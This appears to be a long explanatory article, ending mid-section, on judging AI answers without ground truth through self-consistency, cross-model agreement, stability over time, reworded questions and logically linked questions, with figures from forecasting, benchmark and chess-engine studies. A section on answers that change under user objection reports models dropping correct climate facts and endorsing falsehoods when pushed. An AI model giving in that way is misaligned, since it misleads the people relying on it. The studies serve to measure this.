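# Consistency and agreement checks as evidence of correctness without ground truth

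## What can be learned about an answer that nobody can check

Consistency and agreement checks are ways to judge an AI system's answers without knowing the correct ones. An evaluator compares an answer with the same model's answers to the same question or related ones, with other models' answers, or with answers the model gave a few months earlier. Psychologists have long examined their tests in much the same way. The approach matters for AI because models now answer many questions whose answers nobody can check.

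Suppose someone asks a forecasting system, in December 2026, how likely it is that a recession will begin in the United States before the end of 2028. The system answers 35%, and the person probably has no better estimate to compare it with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the accuracy of several AI systems is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The human baseline dates from 2024, so the comparison rests on extrapolation. In a more recent comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to tell from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Nobody can check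 the 35% for two years. Even then, the outcome will be weak evidence of whether the estimate was good, since 35% is compatible with a recession and with none.

The person can ask today for the chance that a recession will begin before the end of 2027. Any recession that begins by then also begins by the end of 2028, so this chance cannot be higher than the chance for 2028. If the system answers 45%, the two numbers cannot both be right. If it answers 20%, the numbers are consistent, but it is less clear what the person has learned.

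### Why the truth may be missing

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known from some source other than the system under test. A label is a recorded correct answer, and a label-free check is one that uses only the system's answers.

The truth of a forecast does not exist yet, and waiting usually supplies it, but not always. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. He found that many were too vague to score and that the information needed to score the precise ones could be hard to find. Some outcomes are never observed. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, mention predictions that a suspect will commit another crime. If the court jails the suspect, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

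In other cases the answers could be checked, but doing so would be too expensive. A doctor could check each of ten thousand machine-written summaries of patient records, but no hospital will pay for that. People may also disagree about what the right answer is. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, cites MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare pairs of chatbot answers. Its more than 5,000 human judgments agree with one another only 80% of the time. Sometimes the system is better at the task than anyone who might correct it. In chess, the standard example, game results show that an engine plays well overall, but no human can say whether its evaluation of one difficult position is accurate.

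These cases need different remedies. If the obstacle is cost, a few hundred labels on a random sample are enough to measure how well a cheap check works. If the obstacle is time, last year's forecasts can serve as the sample. If experts continue to disagree, more money or time helps little, because someone first has to decide whose answer counts. For the superhuman chess engine, a label would have to come from a stronger player, and there may not be one.

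### Consistent and wrong

Measurements can be consistent and still wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy, someone who weighs 70 kilos will get a reading of 72 every time. Averaging more readings does not help, because averaging removes only the part of the error that varies. NIST, the American standards institute, calls the remaining part systematic error and defines it as the mean of infinitely many repeated measurements minus the true value. NIST adds that nobody can know this error completely, because nobody can completely know the true value. Checking against a second scale from the same faulty batch would not help either, because it would give the same wrong reading.

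A different check does catch the fault. The person weighs a five-kilo bag, which reads 7, and then steps on the scale holding it, which reads 77. Since 72 and 7 make 79, the three readings cannot all be right, and the owner can tell this without a reference weight. But a scale that exaggerated every weight by 3% would pass the same test, because adding 3% to each part adds 3% to the whole. Every check misses some errors in this way, because some wrong answers satisfy the tested relation as well as the right ones do.

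*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, so a reader can tell that it has made a mistake without comparing the numbers. A model that accepts the second claim and rejects the first is wrong about both, but its answers are as consistent as those of a model that is right about both.

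A contradiction between answers proves that at least one is wrong, but agreement, however extensive, does not prove that any is right. Corrada-Emmanuel states this for two experts who take the same test. They cannot both have full marks if they disagree on any question, but if they agree on every question, they could have any score from zero to full marks. If they disagree on three of ten yes-or-no questions, one of them must have made at least two mistakes, whatever the subject of the test. If they agree on all ten, one possible answer key makes both experts right on every question and another makes both wrong on every question, and we cannot tell from their answers which key is correct.

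As Fluri and colleagues note, a violated check does not show which answer is wrong. The check must also be sound. If two claims are meant to exclude each other but are both true, a model that accepts both has made no mistake.

### What a passed check is worth

Concord proves nothing, but it can still be evidence. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are correct, and that 95% of the correct answers pass some check while 60% of the wrong ones also pass. (A correct answer can fail because the check compares it with a second answer, and the second may be the wrong one.) Out of 1,000 answers:

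| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 665 | 180 | 845 | 79% |
| Fail | 35 | 120 | 155 | 23% |

Passing the check raises the probability that an answer is correct from 70% to about 79%, and failing lowers it to about 23%. The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the check, the odds that the answer is correct are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. A pass multiplies them by 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. These multipliers are likelihood ratios, which divide the rate at which correct answers give a result by the rate at which wrong answers give it.

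A pass is weak evidence here because 60% of wrong answers also pass. Passing more of the correct answers would barely help. Even if all of them passed, the probability that an answer that passes is correct would rise only to 80%. The pass rate among wrong answers matters much more. If only 10% of them passed, that probability would be 96%. If 95% of them passed, it would stay at 70%, the same as before the check.

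A second check with the same pass rates would raise the 79% to about 85% if the wrong answers that passed the first check were no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the second. That is a strong assumption, because a model with a firm misconception will tend to apply it in both checks, in which case the second pass adds almost nothing.

### The signals and how researchers score them

The checks measure one model's consistency, agreement between models, and stability over time. The simplest measure of a model's consistency is self-consistency, the share of its repeated answers to one question that match its most common answer. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question fifty times and picks B forty times, its self-consistency is 0.8. Repeating a question exposes mistakes that the model makes only some of the time, but not habitual ones. Linked questions, like the two about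 the recession, can expose some habitual mistakes. A consistency check on linked questions tests whether the answers satisfy a relation that the true answers must satisfy.

Cross-model agreement means that different models give the same answer to the same question. Comparing their answers can expose a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that they all make, so agreement's value as evidence depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. A check of stability over time compares a system's answers to the same question on different dates, such as in March and June. If the answer to a question about a settled fact changes, at least one of the answers was wrong. But news between the two dates may be a good reason to change a forecast, and a forecast that never changes may only show that the system has ignored the news.

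To find out whether such a signal tracks correctness, researchers compute it on questions with known answers and score how well it does. One such score, AUROC, is the chance that the signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The check in the table above would score 0.675. AUROC depends only on the order of the signal's values, so a signal of 0.99 for every wrong answer and 0.995 for every correct one would have a perfect AUROC, even though its values would be a very poor guide to how much to trust each answer.

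The Brier score does take the level into account. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in an earlier round of ForecastBench. In the worked example, a person who assigned 70% to every answer would score 0.21, and one who used the check to assign either 79% or 23% would score 0.17. Rank correlation measures whether higher values of the signal go with higher values of correctness, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.44 in the example.

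Much of the evidence comes from a few test sets. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions with four options each. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a school competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The format affects what agreement means. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that a model picking at random among four options would still agree with itself about a quarter of the time, whereas random answers on AIME would almost never match. Ding also found that a minority of the GPQA questions looked ambiguous or wrongly marked. For one of them, the official answer is B but all four models in a comparison answered D, which could be a shared error or a mistake in the key.

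### From questions with answers to questions without

People use label-free signals to judge answers that nobody can check, but researchers can validate any such signal only on questions with labeled answers.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much worse a detector of shared mistakes performs on unfamiliar datasets. They trained it on labelled examples to pick out false claims that two models both accept, using the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on and 0.64 on datasets it was not trained on. On Geometry of Truth, a dataset of simple true and false statements, someone who reviewed the top tenth of the detector's ranking would have caught 78% of the shared mistakes if the detector had been trained on that dataset, and 38% if it had been trained on another. In 67 of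 428 combinations of model pair and unfamiliar dataset, the ranking was worse than chance.

A trained detector is an extreme case, because it can rely on peculiarities of the data it learned from. A plain contradiction, however, shows an error in a forecast for 2028 just as it does in a sum, and no validation study is needed. The value of a pass may not carry over to questions nobody can check, since it depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with and how many of the wrong ones pass. Suppose the rates in the table come from exam questions, and that on the questions nobody can check, only half of the answers are correct and 80% of the wrong ones pass. An answer that passes then has a 54% chance of being correct, while the user believes the chance is 79%.

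The shift would probably often go in this direction. Labelled questions are mostly ones that someone could answer, so as a group they are probably easier than the questions for which people most want a label-free check. No one can measure the difference directly without the missing labels.

Some forecasting questions also have answers that nobody can check. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems have matched top humans on ordinary questions, which resolve one way or the other. Alexander adds that it is not yet clear how far this extends to conditional questions (if one party wins the election, how likely is a stock market crash?) and to causal questions, whose answers nobody ever observes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on them. For causal questions, the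 institute's researchers have turned to *Freeciv*, a strategy game in the style of *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and see what follows, which gives them labels they can't get in the real world. The results will bear on real forecasts only to the extent that a model's accuracy drops about as much between ordinary and causal questions in the game as it does outside it.

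## Asking one model the same question again, reworded or at a later date

Asking a model the same question again takes fewer resources than any other label-free check. It needs only one model and works on any question, including causal questions whose answers nobody ever observes. A detective asks a witness to repeat a story in the hope that an invented one will change, but a language model's answers change because of random sampling. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the answers can differ. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the second answer will normally repeat the first and provide no new information.

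Fifty answers to one question are fifty draws from a distribution that the model and the wording determine. More draws make the estimate of that distribution more precise, but they cannot show whether it centres on the truth. Rewording the question or waiting three months can change the distribution. This may expose mistakes that plain repetition misses, but an answer may also change for good reasons.

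### Repeating the question word for word

Self-consistency began as a way to raise accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang and colleagues had a model reason its way to an answer several times, ignored the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. This is called majority voting, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer. Ding points out that people began using the winner's share of the votes as a confidence score later. This score, also called self-consistency, is n/K if the most common of K answers occurs n times.

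Voting helps when the model's most probable answer is the right one. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of 9 answers is right 73% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same majorities are right 27% and 15% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread out, but on hard questions the wrong votes often concentrate on one answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites work by Bahuguna in which majority voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions for one model and on 66% for another.

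With few samples, self-consistency also comes out too high. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* that on average it exceeds the true probability of the model's most common answer, because chance helps decide which answer wins. A model equally likely to give either of two answers should score 0.5, but it will average 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50. Self-consistency figures are therefore best compared when they use the same number of samples. The share of all answer pairs that match does not have this bias, but it estimates the chance that two answers agree, which is a slightly different quantity.

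Counting matches is easy for option letters and whole numbers. It is harder in free text, where "Paris", "It is in Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer in different words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a measure called semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* the following year. They sample several answers and group those that a second language model judges to imply each other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across these groups. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all groups, where p is a group's share of the answers. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. If they fall into groups of seven, two and one, it is about 1.16, and if no two mean the same, it is about 3.32. High values suggest that the model is making something up.

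Low semantic entropy is harder to interpret. Althoubi reports an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers to each question and singled out the mistakes for which all fifteen meant the same thing. Semantic entropy distinguished these mistakes from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.88 for mistakes where the answers varied in meaning. The 0.46 follows almost from the definition, because fifteen wrong answers with the same meaning already have the lowest possible entropy, and correct answers can match that but not go lower.

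### Fifty answers to each question

Ding's audit of July 2026 gives the most detailed figures on how common such mistakes are. For an assignment in a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each put GPQA Diamond and AIME questions to models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question fifty times. This produced 265,000 answers to 394 questions. Ding measured the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the most common answer was right. It was positive for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but only between 0.20 and 0.59. It was mostly higher on AIME, where wrong answers seldom match by chance.

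On GPQA the results were these:

| | Average self-consistency | Majority answer correct | Self-consistency of 0.8 or more | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% of entries | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. Its answer to a GPQA question had a 48% chance of being right, rising to 52% when at least 80% of its samples agreed. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so the check is nearly worthless for this model. For the mini version with step-by-step reasoning, the ratio is about 1.9, which raises the probability from 58% to 72%.

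Ding suspects that later training stages, in which developers reward answers that people prefer, concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The audit did not test this, but it does show that many mistakes were stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. In a smaller check on three Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each, the top model, Opus 4.7, was again the most consistent but not the most accurate. Of its answers with self-consistency of at least 0.8, 36% were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6.

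Agreement was more useful for saving money. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50 and made no more errors. But a second scheme, which passed questions with low agreement from a cheap model to a more expensive one, did worse than using GPT-4.1 mini for every question.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is no longer current, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often today's systems are confidently wrong. In newer models too, self-consistency may stop separating right answers from wrong ones when nearly every answer scores high.

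### Reasoning and repeated mistakes

Ding did not test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, as most leading models now do. Althoubi tested them in September 2026, using Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. This allowed Althoubi to compare the same model with and without reasoning, whereas two different models would also differ in size and training data. Two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, answered every question in five tests eight times in each mode. Including four other models used for comparison, the study collected 74,944 answers.

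Althoubi measured the chance that two of a model's wrong answers to the same question match. If the wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, four of the ten possible pairs match, so this index is 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Because a reasoning model fails on fewer and different questions, perhaps those with a tempting wrong answer, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes had made at least two mistakes. One test had too few such questions for the larger model, but the index still rose in the other nine comparisons. The evidence comes from only two models of one family, but the increase is hard to explain by anything other than the reasoning.

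So reasoning makes a wrong answer more likely to pass a repetition check, but it also leaves fewer wrong answers. The two Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their eight attempts right on an average of 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. For voting, the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

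If reasoning makes a model more accurate but also makes its wrong answers more likely to pass a repetition check, the two effects do not cancel for a user deciding whether to trust a single answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model without reasoning is right 60% of the time, and 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones pass. A pass raises the probability that an answer is right from 60% to 83%. Now suppose that with reasoning the model is right 85% of the time, and half of its wrong answers pass, while the pass rate for right answers stays the same. A pass then raises the probability from 85% to 92%. The user is rightly more confident with reasoning, but most of that confidence comes from the model's general accuracy, which repeating the question cannot reveal.

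Althoubi tried weighting votes by a separate measure of confidence, such as the probability the model had assigned to its own answer, but this never reliably beat plain voting in 280 combinations of method, test and model. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a high probability went with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

### Rewording the question

An incidental feature of a question may cause a model to make a mistake, which it will then repeat for as long as that feature stays. Ding shuffled the options in 48 multiple-choice questions from GPQA. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content under every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models tended to avoid option D, whichever answer was listed there. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy dropped from 50% to 29%, though that figure is uncertain with so few questions. Some of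 the agreement in the main audit must therefore have been on a letter rather than on the content of an answer.

Shuffling the answer options doesn't change a question's meaning, but few other changes are as safe. Blurring a photograph, for instance, may remove the detail the question is about. Khanbayov and Kurban avoided this problem in August 2026 by using charts. A program draws a chart from data, so it can redraw the same data with another plotting library, other colours or another font. This changes the image but not the correct answer, which the researchers know exactly because the program has the data. They drew each of 1,050 charts in eight styles and asked three small open-weight models questions about them, such as which value was the highest. They set the temperature to 0 so that any difference between a model's answers came from the drawing.

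Depending on the model, 59% to 73% of charts got at least two different answers across their eight drawings. The choice of plotting library mattered more than twice as much as any other style feature. For all three models, agreement across eight drawings predicted correctness better than agreement across eight repeated answers to one drawing, and the majority answer was right more often. Both methods query the model eight times, so the improvement did not come from extra queries. However, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the charts are synthetic.

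Even with perfect rewordings, agreement measures only how concentrated a model's answers are. If the tallest bar in a chart stands at 40, a model that reads 40 in five of the eight drawings and three different wrong values in the rest has an agreement of 0.63. A model that reads 45 in all eight has an agreement of 1. With more drawings, agreement approaches the probability of the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

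### How much agreement would be enough

Khanbayov and Kurban also work out when a majority answer must be right, which depends on how a model's mistakes are spread across different wrong answers. Let L be a number such that no single wrong answer makes up more than 1/L of all the wrong answers. If L is 2, the most common wrong answer makes up at most half of the wrong answers, and so at most 50% of all answers. In that case, if 60% of the model's answers are 40, then 40 must be correct.

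In general, if the correct answer has probability p, the leading wrong answer has probability at most (1 − p)/L. This is at most 1/L, so any answer with a probability above 1/L is correct. At L = 3, a probability above a third is enough. At L = 1, one wrong answer may have all the probability, so the threshold is 100% and no amount of agreement can certify an answer, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

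L was low for the three models. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, its median was between 1.33 and 1.50, so the most common wrong answer typically made up two thirds to three quarters of all wrong answers. The corresponding thresholds are 75% for a median of 1.33 and 67% for 1.50.

These thresholds do not guarantee that an answer is correct. In half of the cases the mistakes were at least as concentrated as the median, and where a model gave the same wrong answer to every drawing, L was 1 and a user who accepted everything above 75% would accept that answer. A guarantee would have to use the lowest L that ever occurs, which is 1 for any model that misreads even one chart the same way every time. The rule also depends on probabilities, and eight drawings give only a rough estimate of them. A wrong answer with a probability of exactly 50% will turn up in five or more of the eight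 drawings 36% of the time. Nobody can compute L without knowing the correct answers. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on generated charts and applying the threshold elsewhere, but they did not try this on real charts, and it again assumes that what holds for questions with known answers also holds for questions without them.

I find the result more useful as an explanation.

It explains the weak signal in Ding's and Althoubi's audits, since L is low when mistakes concentrate on one answer. Training can lower L further. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own majority answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs.

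### Rewordings that change the question

Except with charts and shuffled options, someone has to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing. "How many people live in Paris?" is usually about the city, which has some two million people, while "How big is the population of greater Paris?" is about an area with several times as many, so a model that gives two different figures has made no mistake. In forecasting, an event can have very different probabilities of happening "by June" and "in June". An evaluator who counts every changed answer as an error will partly be measuring the quality of the paraphrases. But keeping only the closest paraphrases weakens the test, because such small changes to the input hardly challenge the model.

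Translation is a rewording with large practical effects. In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London presented a study of how AI models answer questions about climate change. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the models averaged 88.6% correct in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in each language, the models answered at least about one in ten correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili. Someone who asked in both languages would have noticed many of these mistakes without knowing any climate science. Some of the gap may come from the translations.

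The best evidence on current models comes from both repeating questions and varying them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each built around one original. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and close variants. Depending on the model, the rate of succeeding at least once in four attempts was about 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding in all four.

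Most of the drop from 97% to 86% would be expected by chance, since four independent attempts that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed only 89% of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence of special fragility. This is fairly encouraging for label-free checks, because asking again can expose intermittent mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

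### Asking again weeks later

The same question may get a different answer in June than it got in March for at least four reasons. The model's answers may vary from one sample to the next. The provider may have replaced the model without changing the product's name. The system may have found new pages on the web. The correct answer itself may have changed.

Random variation is the first explanation to consider when answers differ, because it is easy to mistake for the others. A model with a constant 70% chance of answering yes will give different answers on two given days 42% of the time, so one answer per date shows very little about whether the model has changed. Ten answers per date are better, but a drop from seven yeses in March to four in June could still easily be due to chance.

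To detect a replaced model, the evaluator has to record the exact version, which providers usually offer to programmers but seldom show to chatbot users. The participants in Ding's audit did not record it, so their data cannot show whether answers were stable over time. Ding later repeated part of the work on one dated version of each model and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the mini version did at the same accuracy. New web pages are easier to deal with, because the evaluator can switch search off or save the pages the system retrieved and supply them again. To prevent changes in the world from affecting the answer, the evaluator can put a date in the question, since the minimum wage on 1 March 2026 is the same whenever someone asks about it.

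Few people have collected such data over time. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of the questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers compared the chatbots' answers by hand with their own and scored them on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and under different wordings. Many answers were accurate throughout. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and in one of these it abandoned a coherent answer.

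A test of stability would miss other faults that Full Fact found. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or did not account for a change in a policy or figure. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks is stable but wrong. Several models also stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and they could repeat that error just as consistently. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them, so correcting those answers would have required changing them.

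When a model changes its answer about a settled fact, the later answer isn't necessarily more likely to be correct, because a new version of a model can lose knowledge as well as gain it. The change is more likely to be a correction if it follows an identifiable event, such as the release of a new official figure, and if the model keeps giving the new answer when the evaluator repeats and rewords the question. If the model returns to its old answer the next day, the change was more likely due to chance.

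A forecast may have to change even if there is no news. The 35% chance of a recession beginning before the end of 2028, for example, should fall to about 11% by 1 June 2028 if no recession has begun and the monthly risk has stayed the same, because most of the forecast period will have passed. If a system still answers 35% without bad economic news to justify it, its answer is stable but almost certainly wrong.

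### Answers that change when the user objects

An answer can also change within seconds, when the user says it is wrong. In the UNESCO study, researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise and invented evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and some went as far as agreeing with falsehoods, for example by denying that CO₂ is the chief cause of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, as Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*.

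Of the correct answers that the models abandoned, they abandoned about 80% at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence.

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer because the user objected, but some answers would have changed anyway if the user had just asked again. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that several earlier studies had no control condition without pressure, so they could not separate these changes from sycophancy. A model may also change its answer because it did not know the correct one in the first place. *SPINE* (2026), which tests models over many turns of conversation, therefore counts giving in as sycophancy only if the model's first reply stated the correct position.

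*Not One Belief* (2026) found that, on short factual questions, challenges without any content turned correct answers into incorrect ones, but neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers. Asking "Are you sure?" would be a useful check if models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but this is roughly the opposite of what the paper found. On such questions, a user who gets a new answer after objecting has no reason to prefer it to the first.

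*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports more hopeful results for problems that a model can work out for itself. The study covers 103,939 graded replies from eight models, two of which were also run with maximum reasoning. Whether a model gave in depended mostly on how much work it took to verify the user's claim and whether training had specifically covered that kind of claim. The user's tactics made almost no difference. Models that could solve a hard problem rarely abandoned the correct answer, and most concessions came from models that could not reliably solve it. With maximum reasoning, the rates at which the two models adopted the user's wrong answers to the hardest puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

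This seems hard to reconcile with the climate results, where models gave up textbook facts. One possible explanation is that a model can solve a puzzle again when someone objects, but cannot check a climate fact by taking measurements. If so, a model keeping its answer after an objection is better evidence of correctness for a puzzle than for a remembered fact. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

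Some objections are valid, so a model that never changed its answer would not be useful either. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave models counterarguments without social pressure, and their answers were still unstable. A researcher can test whether such changes are justified by raising equally persuasive objections to answers already known to be right or wrong. If the model abandons both kinds equally often, a change doesn't indicate whether the original answer was right. Outside such a test, asking the question neutrally in a new conversation, without mentioning the answer one prefers, is safer than arguing with the model and counting its agreement as a second opinion.

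## Asking logically linked questions

A model that gives the same wrong answer fifty times may still contradict it when asked a related question. If a chatbot says a shop closes at six, the user can ask whether the shop is open at seven. Programmers developed this kind of check decades ago because they often don't know what a program should output.

### Relations between outputs

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a reported route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y equals the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can swap the start and destination and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault. The tester can also pick a point on the reported route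 and ask for the shortest distances from the start to that point and from that point to the destination, which must add up to the total.

Chen and colleagues expected a faulty route-finder to make a different error on the return trip, because it would build the route in a different order. But a program that doubled every distance would pass both tests.

They also used outputs that looked correct as starting points. One of their faulty programs finds 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and reports its position correctly, but it cannot find the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40.

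Fluri and colleagues applied the method to AI systems whose answers nobody can check. They choose a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers such that whenever P holds for the questions, Q must hold for the true answers. If P holds but a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. In the recession example, P holds when both questions ask about the same event and the second has a later deadline, and Q holds when the second probability is at least as high as the first. A person must be able to verify P and see why Q follows, but does not need to know any of the answers.

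Four common relations look like this in everyday questions:

| Relation | One question | A linked question | The true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is the museum open on Mondays? | Is the museum closed on Mondays? | One is yes and the other no |
| Implication | Is this soup vegan? | Is this soup vegetarian? | If the soup is vegan, it is vegetarian |
| Monotonicity | How much rent will I have paid by June? | How much will I have paid by December? | The December figure is at least as high |
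| Symmetry | How far is Leeds from York? | How far is York from Leeds? | The distances are equal |

### Chess positions that should score the same

In chess, Fluri and colleagues could test a system that was already better than any human. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). By default, they let it search 400 nodes, which means it examined roughly 400 positions before giving a rating.

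The researchers tested four relations. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the engine's rating of the position. Making the move that the engine recommends should change the rating very little. Swapping the white and black pieces, along with whose turn it is, should not change the rating for the player to move. Rotating or reflecting the board should also make no difference when there are no pawns or castling, because the rules then treat all directions alike. The first three tests used 400,000 positions from master-level games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the last test the researchers generated 200,000 at random, transformed each in seven ways and recorded the largest difference in rating.

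| Change to the position | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Making the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Making the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging the two sides | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

About 180 of the 200,000 synthetic boards had a gap larger than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

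More search helped, but slowly. With eight times as many nodes, the share of recommended moves with a gap above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share with a gap above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%.

Random sampling is inefficient for finding such rare failures, so the researchers also searched for them deliberately. Their program started with 1,000 random boards and kept those whose ratings changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then moved and exchanged pieces to create new boards, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, 0.09% of the boards it produced had a gap above 0.75, compared with 0.01% of random boards. One of two repeat runs reached 0.2%. The program needed no access to the engine's internals.

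### Forecasts and court decisions

The forecasting experiment used the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 questions, with 1,220 variants in all, and took the median of three answers to each. They scored every violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. For negation, this meant that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%.

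| Relation | Sets of questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the monotonicity questions, the models predicted quantities such as the men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028 and three later years. A record time can only fall, but the models' predictions sometimes rose. The last check compares two ways of calculating the chance that two events both happen. One can multiply the chance that a party wins the presidency by the chance that it wins the popular vote if it wins the presidency, or do the same starting with the popular vote. The two results must match.

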